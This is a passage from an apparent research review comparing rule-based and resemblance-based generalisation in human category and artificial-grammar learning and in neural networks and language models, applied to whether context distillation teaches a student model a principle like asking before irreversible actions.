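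In a third experiment, people who had studied the strings rated how sure they were that they had seen each of the 25 possible pairs. Perruchet and Pacteau then simulated a person who rejects any string with an unrecognised pair. The simulation scored 18.9 on the standard test, where real people had scored 17.2. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, similarly found that people's judgements of isolated parts of strings were enough to account for how they sorted whole strings.

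Reber's answer to the idea that people just remember common letter pairs was a 1977 experiment with Lewis, in which people rearranged scrambled letters into legal strings. How often people produced each pair barely correlated with how often it occurred in the strings they had studied (0.04), but correlated strongly with how often it occurred in all the strings of the grammar (0.72), including those they had not been shown. Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau note in *A Reinterpretation of Some Earlier Evidence for Abstractiveness of Implicitly Acquired Knowledge* that this result became one of the main supports for Reber's view in his 1989 review.

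Perruchet and Pacteau found more ordinary explanations for this striking result. The pairs in the studied strings varied much less in frequency than the pairs in the full set (a variance of 3.85 against 35.89), which makes a high correlation harder to obtain. The puzzle letters also came from the strings participants had not studied, so people had more of the letters those strings used. The pairs that were rare in the studied strings included VV, XX, TT and TV, which are easy to remember anyway.

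The better reply comes from transfer tests, which use different letters from the ones people studied. In 1994, Rebecca Gomez and Roger Schvaneveldt repeated the comparison between whole strings and isolated pairs with such a test. On the same scale as above, people who had studied whole strings scored 13.7 on strings with illegal pairs, compared with 2.4 for people who had studied strings from another grammar. People who had studied only pairs showed no transfer. Studying pairs can therefore replace studying whole strings in the standard test, but not when the letters change.

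"Fragment" can also refer to two kinds of knowledge, neither of which is knowledge of a grammar. A person who has often heard the invented word "batubi" might store it as one unit, or might only come to expect "tu" after "ba". Franco and Destrebecqz (2012), in *Chunking or not chunking?*, tested the difference with sequences of targets on a touchscreen. People learned the sequences as units when cues marked where each one began and ended. Without those cues, their performance depended strongly on how likely each target was to follow the one before it.

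### The case for whole examples

Lee Brooks and John Vokey proposed in 1991 that people remember whole strings and compare new ones with them. Someone who remembers MTVVVM would think MXVVVM looks legal. When the letters change, they suggested, people can use an "abstract analogy". BDCCCB has the same shape as MTVVVM, with the same letter at both ends and a triple in the middle. People don't need to have stored a rule, since they can make the comparison when they see the new string. In Brooks and Vokey's experiment, people scored 60% with the original letters and 56% with new ones, but there was no untrained group for comparison.

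Brooks and Vokey tested the idea by separately varying whether a string was legal and whether it differed by only one letter from a string people had studied. People accepted more of the near copies, but they also accepted legal near copies more often than illegal ones, so resemblance to a single string was not the whole explanation. Brooks and Vokey thought that people might pool their memories of several strings, or that a broader measure of resemblance would explain more of the difference between legal and illegal strings.

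But a near copy of a string also shares most of its pairs and triples of letters. In 1994 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire built test strings in which near copies and other strings contained equally common pairs and triples, and the effect of resemblance vanished. This is strong evidence that people do not compare whole strings when the letters stay the same. Knowlton and Squire did not change the letters, so people may still compare whole strings when they have no familiar pairs and triples to rely on.

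### Transfer without a stored rule

Redington and Chater accepted that transfer happens but denied that it shows abstract knowledge. As evidence, they built learners that store only fragments and still transfer.

When each old letter has the same replacement throughout the test, the translation can be easy to find. Suppose a person remembers only that the studied strings began with MS, MV or VX, and the first three test strings are JDHBHF, BFHHHH and JBHFJ. Two different letters follow an opening J, and only M had two possible followers, so J is probably M. B can follow J and can also start a string, so B is V, and F, which follows an opening B, is X. D, the other letter that follows an opening J, must be S, and H is R, the only letter left. The person can then translate the test strings back into the old letters and rely on ordinary memories of the studied strings.

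Redington and Chater also considered the harder case in which the letters change again for every string. Their learner accepts a string if some one-to-one translation of its letters turns it into familiar chunks, and rejects it otherwise. In the small grammar above, BFFG can become MTTX, so a learner with only the five pairs accepts it. In BBFG, both Bs must be Ts, because TT is the only pair that repeats a letter. F must then be X or R, but no pair starts with either letter. The learner therefore rejects BBFG without having stored anything about repetition in general.

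The table gives the percentage of strings that people sorted correctly after a change of symbols, and what Redington and Chater's learners would have scored on the same strings.

| Strings from | People | Pairs | Triples | Triples, with starts and ends marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and Vokey | 56 | 50 | 62 | 67 |
| St. John and Shanks | 59 | 50 | 68 | 72 |
| Altmann and colleagues, first two experiments | 55 | 51 | 53 | 66 |
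| Altmann and colleagues, third | 58 | 53 | 61 | 70 |
| Altmann and colleagues, fourth | 65 | 52 | 58 | 59 |

Pairs are nearly useless for transfer, which fits what Gomez and Schvaneveldt found. Learners that use triples do well, usually better than people. In the fourth of Altmann and colleagues' experiments, however, people beat every fragment learner that Redington and Chater tried. Those people had to find only one translation and could reuse it, whereas the learners started afresh with each string. If the learners had already known the translation, those using triples would have scored 83%.

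None of this shows that people search for translations. The learners also have perfect memory, which people don't, and Redington and Chater offered them only as a proof that fragments could suffice. But that proof is enough to show that transfer doesn't imply a stored rule, because the abstraction could take place during the test. The same doubt applies to an assistant that has learned to ask before deleting files and then also asks before making a bank payment. It might have learned something like the principle, or it might have matched the payment to a stored case when the request arrived. A developer may not care which as long as the matching works, but matching is more likely to fail on a payment that resembles none of the stored cases.

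### Does a harder grammar help to decide?

If people learn rules, a grammar with more rules should be harder to learn. Schiff and Katan tested this across their 56 experiments, which came from 38 publications and used ten grammars. They measured complexity by topological entropy, the rate at which the number of possible sequences grows with length. If w(n) is the number of different sequences of length n that the grammar can produce,

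h = lim (n→∞) ln w(n) / n

A grammar in which each extra letter doubles the number of sequences has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. Reber's 1967 grammar has an entropy of 0.602, so each extra letter multiplies the number of sequences by about 1.83. Entropy and accuracy were significantly correlated across the experiments, which fits the expectation that complex grammars are harder.

This doesn't distinguish between the accounts, because a grammar with more possible continuations normally also has more chunks to remember, and each appears less often in the studied strings. Schiff and Katan also considered only the classic version of the task, where people can score high by knowing only fragments. An experiment by Randall Jamieson and Douglas Mewhort, which Schiff and Katan describe, gives better evidence. It separated the regularity within individual strings from the regularity of the grammar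 that produced them, and only the regularity within strings predicted how well people did.

### Structures that fragments can't capture

To show that people learn more than chunks, an experimenter needs a rule that chunks carry no information about. Shan Jiang and colleagues based one on the tones of Mandarin, which traditionally fall into two types, ping (level) and ze (oblique). In their artificial ten-syllable "poems", each of the last five syllables has the opposite tone type to the syllable five places before it. A poem that begins ze ping ping ze ping must continue ping ze ze ping ze. Pairs and triples of adjacent syllables are too short to include both syllables that the rule connects.

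In *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2018) tried these poems on 17 Chinese students and 17 Western exchange students in Shanghai. Each person heard 48 poems three times, repeating them silently, and then judged 64 new ones. The researchers matched legal and illegal poems for the frequency of their pairs and triples, and made sure no test poem had the same pattern of repetition as a studied one. The Chinese students scored 54% and the Western students 53%. Both scores were reliably above chance, so people had learned something beyond chunks and familiar repetition patterns.

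People may not have learned the whole rule. Each illegal poem broke two of the five links between the halves. If the breaks were spread evenly, someone who had noticed only that the first and sixth syllables have opposite types would reject 40% of the illegal poems and accept all the legal ones, for a score of 70%. An average of 54% therefore requires much less than reliable knowledge of a single link.

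Psychologists describe this inversion rule as going beyond finite-state grammars, which is true if the poems can be any length. But ten-syllable poems have only 32 legal tone patterns, and a finite-state grammar could list them all. The experiments are good evidence that people can learn a link between separated items, but they don't show that anyone has a grammar more powerful than a finite-state one.

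Ling and colleagues' second experiment separated the rule from chunks. Both the legal and the illegal poems included some with common syllable chunks and some with rare ones. Chinese students were sensitive to both the rule and the chunks, but more to the rule. Western students were sensitive to the chunks, while the evidence on whether they had learned the rule was inconclusive. The difference between the groups was large. Chinese students meet this kind of tone pattern in classical poetry at school, so a third experiment applied the inversion to two syllables, "guo" and "you", instead of the tone types. The Chinese students again relied more on the rule, but the difference between the groups was now borderline.

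Ling and colleagues connect the result to earlier findings that East Asians attend more to the whole of a scene and Westerners more to its parts. That could be right, but each group had only 16 to 18 people, and one group was working in its native language. The Western students could tell the syllables apart almost perfectly in a pre-test, but remembering ten of them in a row is harder, and the effort of holding on to them may leave less attention for a pattern that spans all ten. Whatever the explanation, the two groups learned different things from the same examples, so the balance between learning the rule and learning its fragments isn't fixed in people.

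Repetition is a simpler kind of structure, and even infants are sensitive to it. Marcus and colleagues reported in 1999 that seven-month-olds who had heard syllable sequences of one form, such as ABA, could distinguish new sequences of that form from sequences of another, such as ABB. The test syllables were new, so the infants couldn't have relied on familiar pairs. Marcus and colleagues concluded that the infants had learned an algebra-like rule, in which A and B stand for any syllable.

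The infants may have learned something simpler than the rule. An ABB sequence contains a doubled syllable and an ABA sequence doesn't, so an infant who noticed only the doubling could tell them apart. Marcus and colleagues' third experiment removed this cue by comparing AAB with ABB, which both contain a double, but an infant might still notice only whether the double comes first or last. Success with new material doesn't require a symbolic rule either, since Dienes, Altmann and Gao, in *Mapping across domains without feedback*, got a small neural network to transfer its knowledge of a grammar from one set of symbols to another.

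Adults can learn longer patterns. Wu, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Two types of motifs enhance human recall and generalization of long sequences*, had 135 people memorise sequences of 12 colours, shown in groups of four. Some people practised on sequences that shared a pattern of repetition, such as XYYX, which fits both red-blue-blue-red and green-pink-pink-green. In a second experiment with 120 people, the pattern was that one position in each group of four could hold any of three colours while the rest stayed fixed. In both experiments, people who had practised with the pattern recalled new sequences that shared it better than control groups did. Garber and Fiser (2025) also found that people transferred abstract structure to new material in visual learning without feedback.

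However, recall doesn't always show what people have learned. In *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning*, Jenkins, de Graaf and colleagues (2024) found no sign of grammar learning in how well people recalled sequences of shapes, though people did show learning when they judged sequences or filled in gaps. The results may differ from those of Wu and colleagues because Jenkins and colleagues used a grammar with variable transitions, while Wu and colleagues used a few recurring patterns.

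Wu and colleagues explain their findings with a model in which a learner first recodes a sequence according to which items are the same, then forms chunks of the recoded sequence. A chunk such as XYY is therefore a fragment of something abstract, which makes the old dispute between rules and fragments look less like a choice between two options.

There is good evidence that people can learn more than pairs and triples of particular symbols. They can learn patterns of repetition, slots that several items can fill, and links between items several places apart. They also learn a little about where in a string a familiar pair belongs, mostly at the beginning. These regularities hold for material people have never seen, but each is narrower than the rule that produced the examples. In the running example, the nearest equivalent to learning such a regularity is the assistant that asks whenever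 data would be lost. People could have produced the results of all these experiments without learning a complete finite-state grammar.

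## What happens to a rule people were told, once they practise with it?

People in artificial-grammar experiments are never told the rule, whereas in context distillation the teacher, which may be a copy of the student, reads it. A closer human parallel is therefore a person who is told a rule, applies it to a set of cases and then meets new ones. This person remembers answers that came from the rule, much as a student's training data contains them. Psychologists can then test whether the person decides the new cases by the rule or by their resemblance to the earlier ones.

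The comparison is imperfect because the person has read the rule and can go back to it, whereas the student model never reads it during training. In several of the experiments below, people had the rule in front of them or were regularly reminded of it. They should have found the rule easier to follow than a student model would, so it is striking that they sometimes didn't follow it.

### Builders and Diggers

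Scott Allen and Lee Brooks published the standard experiment in 1991. People sorted drawings of invented animals into Builders and Diggers. In one version of the rule, an animal was a Builder if it had at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. Otherwise it was a Digger. The animals' necks and tails also varied, but the rule didn't mention them. After practising on eight animals, people sorted eight new ones. Each new animal matched a practised one except that it had gained or lost its spots. Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, list all the animals, including these two pairs:

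| Animal | Legs | Body | Spots | Neck | Tail | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Six | Round | No | Short | Long | Digger |
| New | Six | Round | Yes | Short | Long | Builder |
| Practised | Two | Round | Yes | Long | Long | Digger |
| New | Two | Round | No | Long | Long | Digger |

The new animal in the first pair is a divergent case, because the rule makes it a Builder but it looks almost exactly like a Digger from practice. In the second pair, the rule and the resemblance indicate the same category. The rule sorts every animal correctly, so people who only applied the rule should have done equally well on divergent animals and the others. Allen and Brooks found that people were slower, less accurate, or both on the divergent animals.

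Allen's doctoral thesis, *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*, reports that people usually noticed their mistakes at once, so they had not abandoned the rule and may have used it to check answers that came from memory. The effect remained when they concentrated on accuracy and took much longer to answer. Third-grade children behaved much like adults. But people could rely less on resemblance when Allen altered the rule so that past experience would give the wrong answer for nearly every animal.

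Resemblance may not explain all of the original effect. If people checked the features in the order the rule lists them, with spots last, they would have had to check all three features of every divergent animal but only two of the other new ones, because a change of spots can alter an animal's category only when the first two features disagree. Some animals were also especially easy because they had all three Builder features or none, and no divergent animal was among them. Thibaut and Gelaes moved spots to the middle of the rule and compared only animals that needed three checks. Their 24 students got 10% of the divergent animals wrong and 6% of the others, with response times of 1,576 and 1,519 milliseconds. Neither difference was statistically significant.

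In their second experiment, the new animals differed from the practised ones in body shape instead of spots. Students who saw the drawings for only 0.3 seconds chose the animal with the changed body as the closer match 76% of the time. With these closer matches, another 20 students got 45% of the divergent animals wrong and 3% of the others, although the rule was in view on a sheet of paper throughout. Correct answers took 2,270 milliseconds for divergent animals and 1,644 for the others. Students showed no such difference on the practised animals from the same pairs, so the divergent animals were not simply harder to sort.

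This is good evidence that resemblance can override a rule people know, at least for near copies. Resemblance didn't replace the rule altogether, since anyone who relied on it alone would have got all the divergent animals wrong.

### When does an old case come to mind?

Glenn Regehr and Brooks found in 1993 that the effect appeared only when each animal was drawn as a distinctive whole. It disappeared when they changed the new animals' necks and tails as well as their spots, which made them look much less like the practised ones. Allen found no effect when people read lists of features instead of looking at pictures. The abstract of *Perceptual manifestations of an analytic structure* suggests that distinctive drawings matter because the peculiarities a general description leaves out help people recognise individuals.

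The effect may not require a distinctive whole, though. Thibaut and Gelaes cut the animals into parts and scattered them around the screen, and the effect still appeared. They think a close visual match between the parts can be enough. Brooks and Hannah (2006) similarly found that familiar-looking features influenced people more than new-looking ones that counted equally under the rule, even when people knew the rule from the start.

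Wood (1998), in *On the rules-to-episodes transition in classification*, tried to get people to stop using a simple, perfectly accurate rule by giving them extensive practice, training them on several similar items and making them answer quickly. They still used the rule when they realised an item was new, and relied on resemblance only for new items that they mistook for old ones.

Given Wood's result, the errors on the invented animals look less like a general habit of reasoning by resemblance. People who think they have already sorted an animal have no reason to apply the rule again. In the running example, a human assistant might mistake a request to delete a backed-up file for an earlier request and ask about it needlessly. That kind of mistake would not explain a failure to ask before emailing every customer, because that request looks nothing like a deletion.

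### Simpler rules

A rule that requires two features out of three may encourage people to think about resemblance. Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2002), in *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application*, point out that such a rule amounts to describing a typical Builder and specifying how closely an animal must resemble it. They used stricter rules on drawings made of geometric shapes. Some people had to check for one feature, an upside-down triangle at the side. Others had to check that the triangle, a cross in the centre and a curly line at the top were all present. Some test drawings resembled the practised ones more closely than others did in features the rule didn't mention.

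People using the three-feature rule wrongly rejected 4.6% of the valid drawings that closely resembled practised ones and 6.1% of those that didn't. In the first block of trials, they took 1,166 milliseconds to accept the close matches and 1,276 to accept the others. This gap of 110 milliseconds was down to 37 in the last block, but the change with practice was not statistically significant. With the one-feature rule, resemblance had no consistent effect.

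Some drawings broke the rule but closely resembled practised ones, so the rule and the resemblance favoured different answers. People wrongly accepted 9.1% of these and 10.6% of the rule-breaking drawings that were less similar, a difference that could be chance. If resemblance pulled people towards the wrong answer, they should have wrongly accepted more of the close matches. They also rejected the close matches faster. A simpler explanation is that people take in familiar shapes more quickly, whatever the right answer is.

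Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, reported four experiments with simple, perfectly accurate rules and concluded that people cannot help being influenced by resemblance. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017) gives some of the figures. The first experiment appears to be the three-feature one from 2002, since it has the same rule, numbers of drawings and average gap of 62 milliseconds. In another experiment, people were told after each answer whether it was right. They made fewer errors, but the gap was 114 milliseconds.

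The 2017 paper also simulated the task with a program that chose between applying the rule and recalling examples, depending on which had worked better. With feedback, the program learned to avoid recalling examples, and its gap shrank to 34 milliseconds. People evidently don't just switch to whichever method is more accurate. But resemblance didn't make people accept more of the drawings that broke the rule, at least without feedback, so these experiments are better evidence that resemblance affects how quickly people apply a rule than that it makes them break it.

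### Doctors and earlier patients

Doctors also learn diagnostic rules and then see many patients. Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) found that residents and general practitioners diagnosed skin conditions more accurately if they had already seen a similar case. The advantage remained when the cases were two weeks apart, and it was about the same whether doctors gave a quick first impression or argued for several diagnoses before choosing one. The correct diagnosis was always among the options, so doctors did not do worse on dissimilar cases merely because they couldn't think of the name of the condition.

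*The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* estimates that such specific resemblances account for about 30% of diagnosis in the dermatology studies. In *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, Allen, Brooks and colleagues (1988) found that the particular examples people studied while learning diagnostic rules substantially biased their later accuracy.

Relying on earlier patients can help, because diagnostic rules have exceptions. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found that 12 medical students who had not begun clinical training did better when they used resemblance to earlier cases, especially with atypical patients, while residents did better with a more analytic strategy. Allen also found that remembering the animals they had practised on helped people when the rule was not perfectly accurate. An office assistant might likewise use past cases to decide whether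 a message counts as something that "cannot be undone" when its author can delete it but others may already have read it.

### Two explanations of practice

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that practice moves people from working out answers to remembering them. Children first add small numbers by counting, for example, and later know the sums by heart. His theory assumes that paying attention to something stores it in memory and also retrieves whatever went with it before. Each encounter leaves a separate memory. When a familiar case comes up, the rule and all the relevant memories race to supply an answer, and the more memories there are, the sooner the fastest one arrives. Logan showed that this fits the usual effect of practice on response time,

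RT = a + b N^(−c)

where N is the number of practice trials, a is the shortest time possible, b is how much a person can gain and c is the rate of learning. The theory also predicts that the standard deviation of response times falls with the same exponent, c.

Suppose, for example, that retrieving a single memory takes 2 seconds on average and that retrieval times follow an exponential distribution. The fastest of ten independent retrievals then takes 0.2 seconds on average, and the standard deviation also falls from 2 seconds to 0.2.

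Practice doesn't remove the rule, since adults can still add by counting. But the gains are specific to the practised cases, so Logan expected people to do worse on new ones. On a strict reading of the theory, people who meet a new animal have no stored answer and must fall back on the rule, which is slow but gives the right category. This fits Wood's results well. To explain the 45% error rate on near copies, the theory must also allow a new animal to bring a similar old one to mind. If the old animal's category comes to mind before the person finishes applying the rule, they answer wrongly. If they finish applying the rule first, they answer correctly but don't save the time that memory saves on the other animals.

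In John Anderson's account of practice, by contrast, people start with knowledge they can state, such as a remembered example or a description of the rule. Repeated use turns this knowledge into a procedure of the form "IF this condition holds, THEN do that", which they can carry out without recalling the example or description. Psychologists call this proceduralisation. The procedure works on any case that meets its condition, including new ones, but only in the direction a person has practised. For example, someone who has practised working out what a piece of code does may still be slow to write code that does the same thing.

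Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill*, tested whether people who practise with a rule remember examples, learn a procedure, or both. People memorised eight facts, such as that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 p.m. and Monday at 4 p.m. They then learned that each fact illustrated a rule, which for skydiving was "two days later and one hour earlier". Over four or five days, they practised predicting one time from the other. Remembering an example would help them predict in both directions but only with the same times, whereas a procedure would help with new times but only in the direction they had practised.

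People gradually got better at using a rule in the direction they had practised, and they also did better on problems they had seen before. Anderson and colleagues concluded that learning has four overlapping stages: comparing a problem with a studied example, using a stated rule, using a procedure and remembering specific answers. The participants had to work out the rules from examples, so people who are told a rule at the start may skip the first stage.

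The two explanations make different predictions about a human assistant who has heard the principle "ask before doing anything that cannot be undone" but has practised it only on deletions:

| Request | If memories supply the answer | If a procedure based on the principle supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the only copy of a report | Asks quickly | Asks quickly |
| Email an announcement to every customer | Has no close memory, so goes back to the principle and asks slowly | Asks quickly |
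| Delete a file that has a working backup | May remember similar deletions and ask needlessly | Acts quickly |

The last column is based on the assumption that practice preserves the condition in the principle, which may not be true. Kovacs and Ashby (2022) found evidence that practice with a visual rule linked a set of items that were similar on one visual dimension to a common movement, rather than making the abstract rule itself automatic. By analogy, practice on deletions could leave an assistant with the procedure "IF the request says delete, THEN ask", even if it could still recite the principle.

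The customer email is also where a student model differs most from a person. A person with no relevant memory or procedure can still consult the principle, but a student can do something similar only if training has put a usable form of the principle into its weights.

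## Do neural networks generalise by rule or by resemblance?

Researchers have tried several of the psychologists' tasks on neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models. In artificial grammar experiments, people see a few dozen strings, or at most a few hundred, whereas most earlier simulations trained a network on thousands, and several on 60,000 or more. Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior*, gave people and networks about the same amount of practice. Each of their 56 volunteers sorted 480 strings as correct or wrong, with feedback after every answer, and each network trained on 500 strings.

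Two of the four grammars were finite-state grammars like Reber's. In the "mirrored" grammar, the second half of a string repeated the first half backwards, with each letter replaced by its partner. In the "copied" grammar, the partner letters came in the original order. The team compared feedforward networks, which take in a whole string at once, with recurrent networks, which read it letter by letter and carry information forward. Recurrent networks performed more like people on three grammars. On the more complicated finite-state grammar, people and both kinds of network did about equally well.

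The match is partly due to how Alamia and colleagues chose the networks. They tried 120 combinations of depth and learning rate at each of four network sizes and kept the ones whose final accuracy was nearest to people's. On the finite-state grammars, they passed over recurrent networks that were 2 and 8 percentage points more accurate. But even when chosen this way, the feedforward networks were mostly less accurate than people, and the recurrent networks also resembled people in how accuracy changed with practice and string length.

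Equal accuracy doesn't show that anyone learned the grammar. The researchers made a mirrored string illegal by swapping two different letters within one half. In a four-letter string, this always makes the two middle letters differ, so a learner could reject every illegal string of that length by checking only those two letters. Of the 15 people who practised on this grammar, 12 could neither state the rule nor find the wrong letter in new illegal strings, although they had become better at sorting strings.

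Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Dual Simple Recurrent Network Model for Chunking and Abstract Processes*, built a model with separate recurrent networks for chunks and abstract structure. In their task, a target appears at one of four places on a screen, and people press the matching key as fast as they can. The previous two places usually determine the next one. One network predicts the exact place. The other predicts only whether the target will return to where it was two steps earlier, as in 3-4-3 (the form A-B-A), or go somewhere new, as in 3-4-2 (A-B-C). The model combines the two predictions using a fixed weight.

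In one experiment, 24 people did 876 trials, and the model did the same number after 1,000 random warm-up trials. Most triplets followed one sequence, about 8% followed another sequence with the same abstract form, and about 8% broke that form. People responded fastest to the common triplets, slower to rare ones with the same form, and slowest to rare ones that broke it. Neither the exact nor the abstract network could produce this whole pattern alone, but a mix of 80% exact and 20% abstract prediction did. The mix accounted for 77.1% of the variance in response times and 99.7% of the variance in the sequences people later generated themselves. In two other simulations, the figures were 89.0% and 71.8% for response times, and 97.7% and 96.7% for generated sequences.

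Wang and colleagues tuned the mixing weight to fit the human data, so some of this fit comes from the tuning. They also supplied the abstract code, by training one network with A-B-A and A-B-C as its targets. The model is good evidence that people pick up both kinds of structure at once, but it doesn't show that a network would learn the abstract kind without being given it.

The small network that Dienes, Altmann and Gao used for transfer between symbol sets did more of the recoding itself, using what Wang and colleagues describe as an extra layer. After training, the researchers froze the core connections, and the network learned only how to map the new symbols onto its old code. Its transfer therefore depended partly on learning during the test, as it did for Redington and Chater's fragment learners.

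### The partial-exposure test

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed a test that separates rules from resemblance more directly. They call the two ends of the range described earlier "rule-based" (a single feature decides) and "exemplar-based" (overall resemblance decides). Suppose a learner sees a green diamond called a "dax", and a purple diamond and a purple circle each called a "fep", and must then name a green circle. A rule-based learner answers "dax", because colour alone explains all three names. An exemplar-based learner could give either name, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep.

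The customer email from the running example fits the same design:

| Request | Can it be undone? | Kind of request | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the only copy of a report | No | Deletion | Ask |
| Delete a file that has a working backup | Yes | Deletion | Act |
| Save an email as a draft | Yes | Email | Act |
| Email an announcement to every customer (held out) | No | Email | By rule: ask. By resemblance: undecided |

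Some learners simply find colour easier to pick up than shape, so the test needs controls. In the cue-conflict condition, the learner sees only the green diamond and the purple circle. Colour and shape then predict the name equally well, and the answer reveals which feature the learner prefers. In the zero-shot condition, it sees only the two diamonds, so both kinds of learner should call the green circle a dax. Dasgupta and colleagues measure reliance on examples by

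exemplar score = accuracy in the zero-shot condition − accuracy under partial exposure

A rule-based learner scores 0. A learner that gets every zero-shot case right but guesses under partial exposure scores 0.5. Adding the email draft to the training data would therefore make an exemplar-based assistant worse at handling the customer email, even though "act" is the right answer for the draft.

Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard neural networks had strong preferences among features and generalised largely by resemblance. In a simple two-dimensional version, networks fell between a linear model, which scored about 0, and a purely similarity-based method. Larger networks relied more on similarity. They also showed that networks trained on two datasets with the same correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label can behave very differently on the held-out combination. A developer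 therefore needs to check which combinations of features the transcripts contain, as well as how often "delete" goes with asking.

### Prompt and weights

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, applied the test to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer can learn from examples during training, which changes its weights, or from examples in its prompt, which doesn't. Small transformers trained from scratch on artificial stimuli labelled the held-out combination entirely by the rule when the other three came in training. When the three came in the prompt, the models chose each label about equally often, as an exemplar-based learner would.

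Language models behaved differently when Chan and colleagues gave them the test in the prompt, using words for shapes and colours and nonsense words for labels. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, generalised partly by rule, a 7-billion model less so, and a 1-billion model almost purely by resemblance. Small transformers could also learn to use rules from the prompt if their earlier training required it, so the researchers suggested that the structure of natural language teaches large models to do this. They did not test what language models learn in their weights, because that would have required costly retraining.

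Larger models have since moved further towards rules, at least when generalising from examples in the prompt. In the number game, a player sees a few numbers that fit a hidden concept and judges which others fit it. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that people switch flexibly between rules and similarity, whereas language models rely more on mathematical rules and need more examples. In one case from *CogGym* (2026), the numbers shown were 15, 39 and 35. Only two of 11 people thought 41 was likely to fit, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 all accepted it in all ten runs because it is an odd number. The benchmark's creators picked this case because the disagreement was large, so it isn't typical.

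In context distillation, these prompt results apply to the teacher, while the student learns by changing its weights. Later evidence on learning in weights is much less favourable to rules than Chan and colleagues' results with small transformers. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to add two numbers from 0 to 99. It scored 100% when the test problems were picked at random. They then removed a block of 441 neighbouring problems, centred on 50 + 50, from the roughly 10,000 and trained a model on the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply inside the block, even though the model had trained on over 95% of the problems and the same rule of addition applies inside the block.

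The two results may differ because the rules differ. Chan and colleagues' rule amounts to reading one feature and ignoring the other, and each feature had its own part of the input, whereas addition requires several steps. "Ask before doing anything that cannot be undone" is probably in between. It depends on one feature, whether the action can be undone, but the model has to work that out from the request.

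Hu and colleagues also put the rule for addition in the prompt and trained models to recite and apply it step by step. After training on numbers of one to five digits, these models added numbers of up to 12 digits with over 95% accuracy. But the rule was still in the prompt during testing, so this shows only that fine-tuning can teach a model to use a rule it is given.

Pretraining also seems to leave traces of individual examples. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-J, whose training data is public, would use "-ity" or "-ness" to turn invented adjectives into nouns. They compared its choices with those of a program that learns rules and one that compares words with stored examples. Both programs matched GPT-J equally well on adjectives in "-able" and "-ish", where English is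 regular. On those in "-ous", where usage varies, the best example-based version agreed with GPT-J 70.3% of the time and the best rule-based version 65.7%. For "-ive", the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, too close to favour either program. These gaps are small, but GPT-J was also sensitive to how often individual words had occurred in its training data, even in the regular classes, which a plain rule wouldn't explain.

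Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest modern equivalent of an artificial-grammar experiment in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They taught formal grammars to 18 open models, either by fine-tuning or by listing strings in the prompt, and tested whether the models gave legal strings higher probabilities than illegal ones that differed by a single edit. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Every fine-tuned model eventually scored above 0.99, typically with about 512 strings, and most scored higher than they did when given the same strings in the prompt.

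Some of this success could come from recognising fragments. One grammar builds its strings from short blocks such as 987 and 123. A random edit will often break a block, and a learner could notice that without knowing how the blocks combine. When Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five of the grammar's rules, fine-tuned and prompted models did equally well, and both handled only the smallest change. We can infer little from this about whether they had learned the original rules, because a learner that knew those rules exactly would also struggle with a different grammar.

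### The same facts in the prompt and in training

The gap between how models use information in the prompt and how they use information learned in training is clearer for facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" doesn't automatically learn that B is A. For instance, training on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" doesn't enable it to say who the first woman in space was.

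Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material in its prompt and through fine-tuning. One dataset had 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model answered questions that reversed the order of the original sentences almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero on them because it always preferred names that had ended training sentences.

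The researchers then used the inferences a model could draw from text in its prompt to improve the training data. They had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence, and also read the whole dataset and write out what followed from each document combined with the others. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences brought accuracy on the celebrity reversals close to that of the prompted model.

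A richer dataset used 2,200 short documents to describe 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. After plain fine-tuning on it, the model got some reversals right, perhaps because it could also work out the answer from related facts. The prompted model still did better on reversals and simple deductions, and fine-tuning with the added inferences often did better than either. But neither prompting nor the added inferences helped much with categories that had only one fact in the documents. On some tests, a smaller Gemini model also did worse with the dataset in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning, so the prompt's advantage depends on the model.

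Context distillation resembles this augmented training. The teacher works out what the principle implies and the transcripts record its conclusions, so the student doesn't have to draw them itself during fine-tuning, which it might do badly. However, Lampinen and colleagues' instructions for writing inferences included examples of reversals, so the new training data covered the same kind of question as the test. The student likewise benefits only from the kinds of request the teacher receives, so it could help to have the teacher list the kinds of action the principle covers, then write requests for each.

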